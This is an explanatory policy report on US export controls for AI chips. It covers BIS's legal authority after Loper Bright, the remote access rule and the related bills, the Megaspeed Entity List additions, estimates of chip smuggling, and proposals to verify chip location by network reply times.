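In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) describes this as a particular concern for agencies such as BIS, which justifies Entity List additions by the broad term "national security". The effect on BIS may be smaller than on other agencies, because the Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress had exempted export controls from that Act's judicial review provisions. A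 judge who does interpret the 2018 Act, for example in a penalty case, now has less reason to adopt BIS's view.

### A rule that BIS had asked Congress to authorise

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to items, as well as their export, reexport and transfer. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate has not passed it. Under the bill, officials would have to determine that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Commerce Secretary to tell congressional committees about planned rules and their economic impact,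 but not to get the committees' approval.

Supporters argued that BIS needed the bill. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in June that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on controlled chips remotely. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* more cautiously describes what "many perceive to be a gap". BIS had backed the bill, but in November it issued the remote access rule without the bill. WilmerHale infers that BIS had believed it needed a change in the statute, and doubts whether the existing Act supports every part of the rule.

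According to Greenberg Traurig, the government defends the rule as a logical extension of the controls on shipping chips to Chinese-owned companies. The wording of the licence requirement supports this, because it covers people who export, reexport or transfer chips, and Congress defined an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use. An agency may also want clearer authority even when it already has some, and judges usually give little weight to bills that have not passed.

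How well that answer works depends on what has happened to the chips.

| Event | Does it fit the 2018 Act? |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships H100s to Osaka, knowing that the operator will rent 800 to a Shanghai company's subsidiary | Yes, as an export or reexport |
| The operator bought them for Japanese customers and later rents 800 to the subsidiary | Arguably, as a change in end use |
| The operator already rented 800 to the subsidiary before 19 November 2026 and simply continues | Hardly, since nothing moves and no use changes |
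| A cloud company rents the subsidiary 5,000 H100s in Virginia | No |

BIS is most open to legal challenge on the third row. Under the 90-day deadline, BIS treats continuing an existing service as requiring a licence, and no term in the Act obviously covers that. BIS can refuse the operator's next shipment, but a court might find that continuing the service in the meantime is not a violation.

The fourth row shows what the bill would add. According to Latham & Watkins, it would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to any item subject to the EAR. A chip in Virginia is such an item. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

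### Which texts decide what a clause covers

With so few court judgments, companies learn what a scope clause covers mostly from BIS documents. These differ in legal force, and the table lists the most binding first.

| Source | Whom it binds | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the regulations | Everyone it covers, and BIS until it amends the text | Comments, an *ultra vires* suit, or a defence in a penalty case |
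| "Is informed" letter | The company that receives it | An appeal within BIS, or a licence application |
| Preamble to a rule | Nobody directly | Comments, or an argument that the text means something else |
| Published guidance | Nobody directly, but readers lose the excuse of ignorance | A request for an advisory opinion, or a defence in a penalty case |
| Advisory opinion | Mainly useful to the company that asked, on the facts it gave | A new request, or an appeal within BIS |
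| Settlement | The company that signed it | Others can argue the point again, at their own risk |

Preambles and guidance matter because a judge may adopt an agency's reading of its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed this only when a regulation remains genuinely ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary tool of interpretation. The reading must also be reasonable, reflect the agency's considered position and expertise, and not take companies by unfair surprise. Unfair surprise is the obvious obstacle to BIS's 2026 account of what "for an entity" meant in 2023. The May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries is easier to defend because BIS could point to a requirement it had published in October 2023.

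Guidance can also relax a rule that remains in the regulations. GAO concluded that the May 2025 press release abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to report new rules to Congress. That conclusion did not settle whether a company could safely rely on the release. If BIS had changed its mind and pursued a sale from that period, the company could have argued that it was unfair to punish it for trusting an official announcement. American courts accept a version of that defence in criminal cases, but it protects a company less than an amended regulation would.

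An "is informed" letter has legal force. In April 2025 BIS used one to tell Nvidia that the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, now needed a licence, and Nvidia announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion. That May BIS restricted sales of chip-design software to China by writing to the main suppliers, then withdrew the letters about five weeks later. National Law Review reports that under the remote access rule, BIS can send such a notice if it sees an unacceptable risk that specified items will be put to a restricted data-centre use. Suppliers that don't receive a letter may not know that a rival has.

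Under part 756 of the EAR, a company directly harmed by a BIS action can appeal to the agency's head, the Under Secretary, within 45 days, but it cannot appeal a regulation this way. A company on the Entity List instead asks the committee that maintains the list to remove it. For most suppliers, asking BIS for an advisory opinion is easier, but they have to describe their plans to the agency that enforces the rules, and the answer may be unfavorable.

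Settlements have the least legal force but a lot of practical influence, because companies risk so much by refusing one. The maximum civil penalty is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Seagate's $1.1 billion in sales could in theory have led to a penalty of about $2.2 billion, and it agreed to pay $300 million.

A company that refuses to settle gets a hearing before an administrative law judge. The Under Secretary reviews the outcome, and only then can the company go to court, where the 2018 Act does allow review of penalties. Even in court, the company may not see all the evidence. Visual Compliance's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) reproduces a summary that describes a procedure for BIS to give a court classified information privately, without showing it to the company.

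## Can anyone tell where a chip is after it is sold?

BIS must find out about a sale before it can penalise the supplier. Several BIS rules also depend on which country a server is in, which company owns it and which customers rent it, all of which can change after delivery. A server that a supplier lawfully sends to Kuala Lumpur in March may be in Shenzhen by June, and the supplier's sales records would not show the move.

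### How many chips go astray?

Smugglers don't declare their chips to customs, so researchers have to work from press reports, sellers' claims and other traces, then guess how much they have missed. In a June 2025 estimate for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is at least twenty times the bottom, so the median on its own is a weak basis for policy.

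In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that is about 27,000 chips, or fewer if the buyers paid a premium. Because the $1 billion is a minimum and covers only three months, it is consistent with almost any estimate in the wider range.

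Neither figure includes the TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts the number of dies that Huawei allegedly obtained through front companies at more than 2 million. Both figures also exclude chips that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries bought when no licence was required, and chips that Chinese customers rent.

Court cases give firmer numbers, but only for the smuggling that investigators caught. In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people in connection with 400 Nvidia A100 chips, the model before the H100, which they said had gone to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The charges also covered planned exports of ten H100 machines and 50 H200s, which officers stopped. A month later the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded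 guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. It valued the H100s and H200s in that case at $160 million or more, including attempted exports.

In the largest case, which is still an allegation, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If all of that were eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, it would be about 67,000 chips, nearly half of Grunewald and Fist's median for a whole year. If prosecutors prove it, this one case would make the bottom of their range hard to believe.

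### Seven companies on the Entity List

On 23 November 2026 BIS added seven companies to the Entity List:

- in Singapore, the cloud company Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese internet group Alibaba
- in Malaysia, Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International
- in Thailand, Megaspeed (Thailand)

Suppliers now need a licence to send the listed companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, and notes that BIS did not claim any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed maintains that it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba calls the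 listing of Apex an error and plans to contest it, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. That will be difficult because even proof that Apex never diverted a chip would not fully answer a claim about future risk.

The investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. That June, American and Singaporean officials also made an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), an automated news digest. BIS listed the company seventeen months after that check. Policy may partly explain the delay,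 since CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, whereas from 2018 to 2024 it had made additions every 35 days on average.

The listing also set off a dispute about origin. In Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire points out that BIS left out the footnote that extends some listings to foreign-made goods. A BIS spokesperson replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. BIS is right about the chips, because the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule already subjects them to the EAR everywhere. McGuire's point still matters for ordinary equipment, such as a hard drive from a Thai factory, which could fall under a footnote 4 listing but probably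 stays outside this one.

### Paper, reports and visits

The oldest check is a signed statement in which the buyer names the end user and the intended use. For many larger licensed exports to China, BIS requires one from the Chinese commerce ministry. Prosecutors can use the statement if it proves false, but it records only the buyer's stated intentions on the day of signing.

BIS also relies on Chinese buyers of H200s, and on data centres under the remote access rule, to check their customers. For H200s, BIS committed in January 2026 to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the exporter's certifications by any method it considers appropriate.

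According to A&O Shearman, suppliers that use the exception for American-owned recipients in Malaysia and the four other newly restricted countries must now report to BIS every month. The reports cover shipments that BIS would otherwise never see, since nobody applies for a licence for them. They show who received the chips, but BIS would need another source to learn that a recipient had later moved them.

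On a visit, an inspector can count machines and read their serial numbers. Checking 10,000 H100s means checking about 1,250 servers, which is feasible at one site but not at every site every month. American officials also need the host government's consent, and a Chinese company may not agree to an inspection without approval from the Chinese ministry. Vendors can get access more easily because they can make visits a condition of sale. NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

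### What a reply time can prove

A chip can help show where it is by answering a message over the network, a method engineers call delay-based location verification. Grunewald explains the procedure in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

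Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore queries a server that should be in Johor, just across the strait, and the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds. If the signal travelled through optical fibre, the server is at most 400 kilometres away. Some links, such as radio, carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, which raises the limit to 600 kilometres. Both limits exclude Hainan, an island in the far south of China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. An answer from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

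A slow answer proves much less. A 30-millisecond answer could come from a server up to 3,000 kilometres away, or from one in Johor behind a congested network. The verifier can repeat the query and keep the fastest answer, because congestion only adds time. It can also query from several landmarks, draw a circle around each showing how far away the server could be, and see where the circles overlap.

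Published error figures differ because they measure different things. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a US think tank, gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the calculation method. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports such legislation, puts the median error at about 60 miles (97 kilometres) and describes that as enough to identify the country almost every time. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's best case of about 20 miles (32 kilometres), which is still too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. If an American company's subsidiary in Johor sold its servers to the Malaysian operator next door, the sale would need a licence, but the reply times would hardly change.

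GPS is far more precise, accurate to a few metres in good conditions, but IAPS advises against relying on it alone because its signals are easy to fake and often don't reach inside data centres. IAPS expects a system based on reply times to need no new hardware and to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research finding that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

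The method also depends on knowing that the right chip answered. Chips prove their identity with secret keys stored inside them. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that somebody with physical access might extract these keys, and propose identifying each chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. IAPS expects the location method to deter most smugglers but not necessarily a well-equipped state.

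### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a check of this kind for chips classified under 3A090 and 4A090. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a lay reader's critique, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear monitoring.

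Under that wording, a chip that reached Malaysia before the deadline and stayed with the same owner for the same use would not need a mechanism. The requirement would therefore not cover many of the chips already abroad, even though a software update could add a mechanism to some of them.

The bill is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last of the committee and party leaders whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If it becomes law that month with the March deadline unchanged, the requirement would have to be in place by December 2027. The same package contains the MATCH proposal on allies' chipmaking machines and the AI Overwatch Act, which would tighten limits on chip sales to China and on Chinese companies'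 remote access.

Nvidia acted first, announcing on 30 November that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify which chips they have and where they are for BIS audits, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips. At about 1.3 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100s would draw 130 megawatts, less than a tenth of Malaysia's data-centre capacity, though much of that capacity is used for other work.

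According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The software works with the H100 generation, but it provides cryptographic proof of identity only for the two later generations. Nvidia has given no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalties for operators that refuse.

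### Objections from vendors, host countries and users

Chipmakers first objected that the technology wasn't ready. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its November announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks in general are infeasible. The industry's doubts remain reasonable for checks that must hold up against a determined adversary, which are harder to build.

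Both supporters and opponents of verification have commercial interests. The industry association fears it would reduce exports, while three security firms told Congress it would speed up approvals and raise sales. Sputnik notes that these firms develop location-tracking technology.

Another objection is that any remote check could become a way to spy on a chip or switch it off. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill prohibits these things. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that impairs a chip, such as a kill switch, so under that wording a vendor could still add one voluntarily. The worry has some basis, since IAPS itself discusses regulators disabling or slowing chips whose location they cannot verify.

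China made a similar complaint as a destination country. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip, and pointed to American calls for location tracking. Governments friendlier to Washington could also object to a foreign company collecting data in their data centres for a foreign agency. Malaysia's planned disclosure duty suggests one answer, which is for operators to report to their own government and let it decide what to pass on.

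Knowing who uses a server raises more privacy concerns than knowing where it is. A server's reply time reveals almost nothing about the tenant, but the customer records that BIS expects suppliers to obtain may reveal a good deal. CAIS Action Fund says that companies would prove their chips' locations without direct government tracking, and that on-site audits could cover data centres with no outside connection. It is still unclear what would happen to the data afterwards. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive Fleet Intelligence data outside audits.

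Operators could also benefit from location checks. IAPS suggests that reliable verification would reduce the need for licence requirements on whole countries. BIS has not yet relaxed its rules in this way in Malaysia, where a local operator still needs a licence even if it can prove where every chip is.

### What an enforcer has to observe

| Connecting factor | Fact to establish | When | Who has the evidence |
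|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of inputs | Which tools and know-how the factory used | Once, at manufacture | The foundry and its toolmakers |
| Destination | Whether the chip has crossed a border | At every shipment | Customs offices, carriers and the buyer |
| Headquarters | Who ultimately owns or runs the buyer | At every sale | Company registers and the buyer |
| Continuing use | Who runs work on the chip, and how much | For as long as the chip works | The data-centre operator and its resellers |

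Rules based on origin are the easiest to enforce because a chip's origin never changes and only a few foundries can make advanced chips. This gives BIS a practical reason to base its jurisdiction on origin. BIS still needs one of the other three facts to decide which sales to stop.

Location verification helps most with enforcing limits on a chip's destination. It lets an enforcer check later whether the chip is still in the permitted country, even if nobody saw it leave, instead of having to spot the one unlawful border crossing among thousands of lawful ones. It helps little with the headquarters test, because a chip in Rotterdam responds equally quickly whether its owner's parent company is in The Hague or Shanghai.

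A chip's correct location can be misleading when the chip is used remotely. If the Osaka operator rents 800 H100s to a Shanghai company's subsidiary without the necessary licence, location checks will correctly show every chip in Japan, where it should be. To find the violation, an inspector would have to compare the operator's list of tenants with the number of chips each one uses. That could take an afternoon, provided that Japan admits the inspector and the list is accurate.
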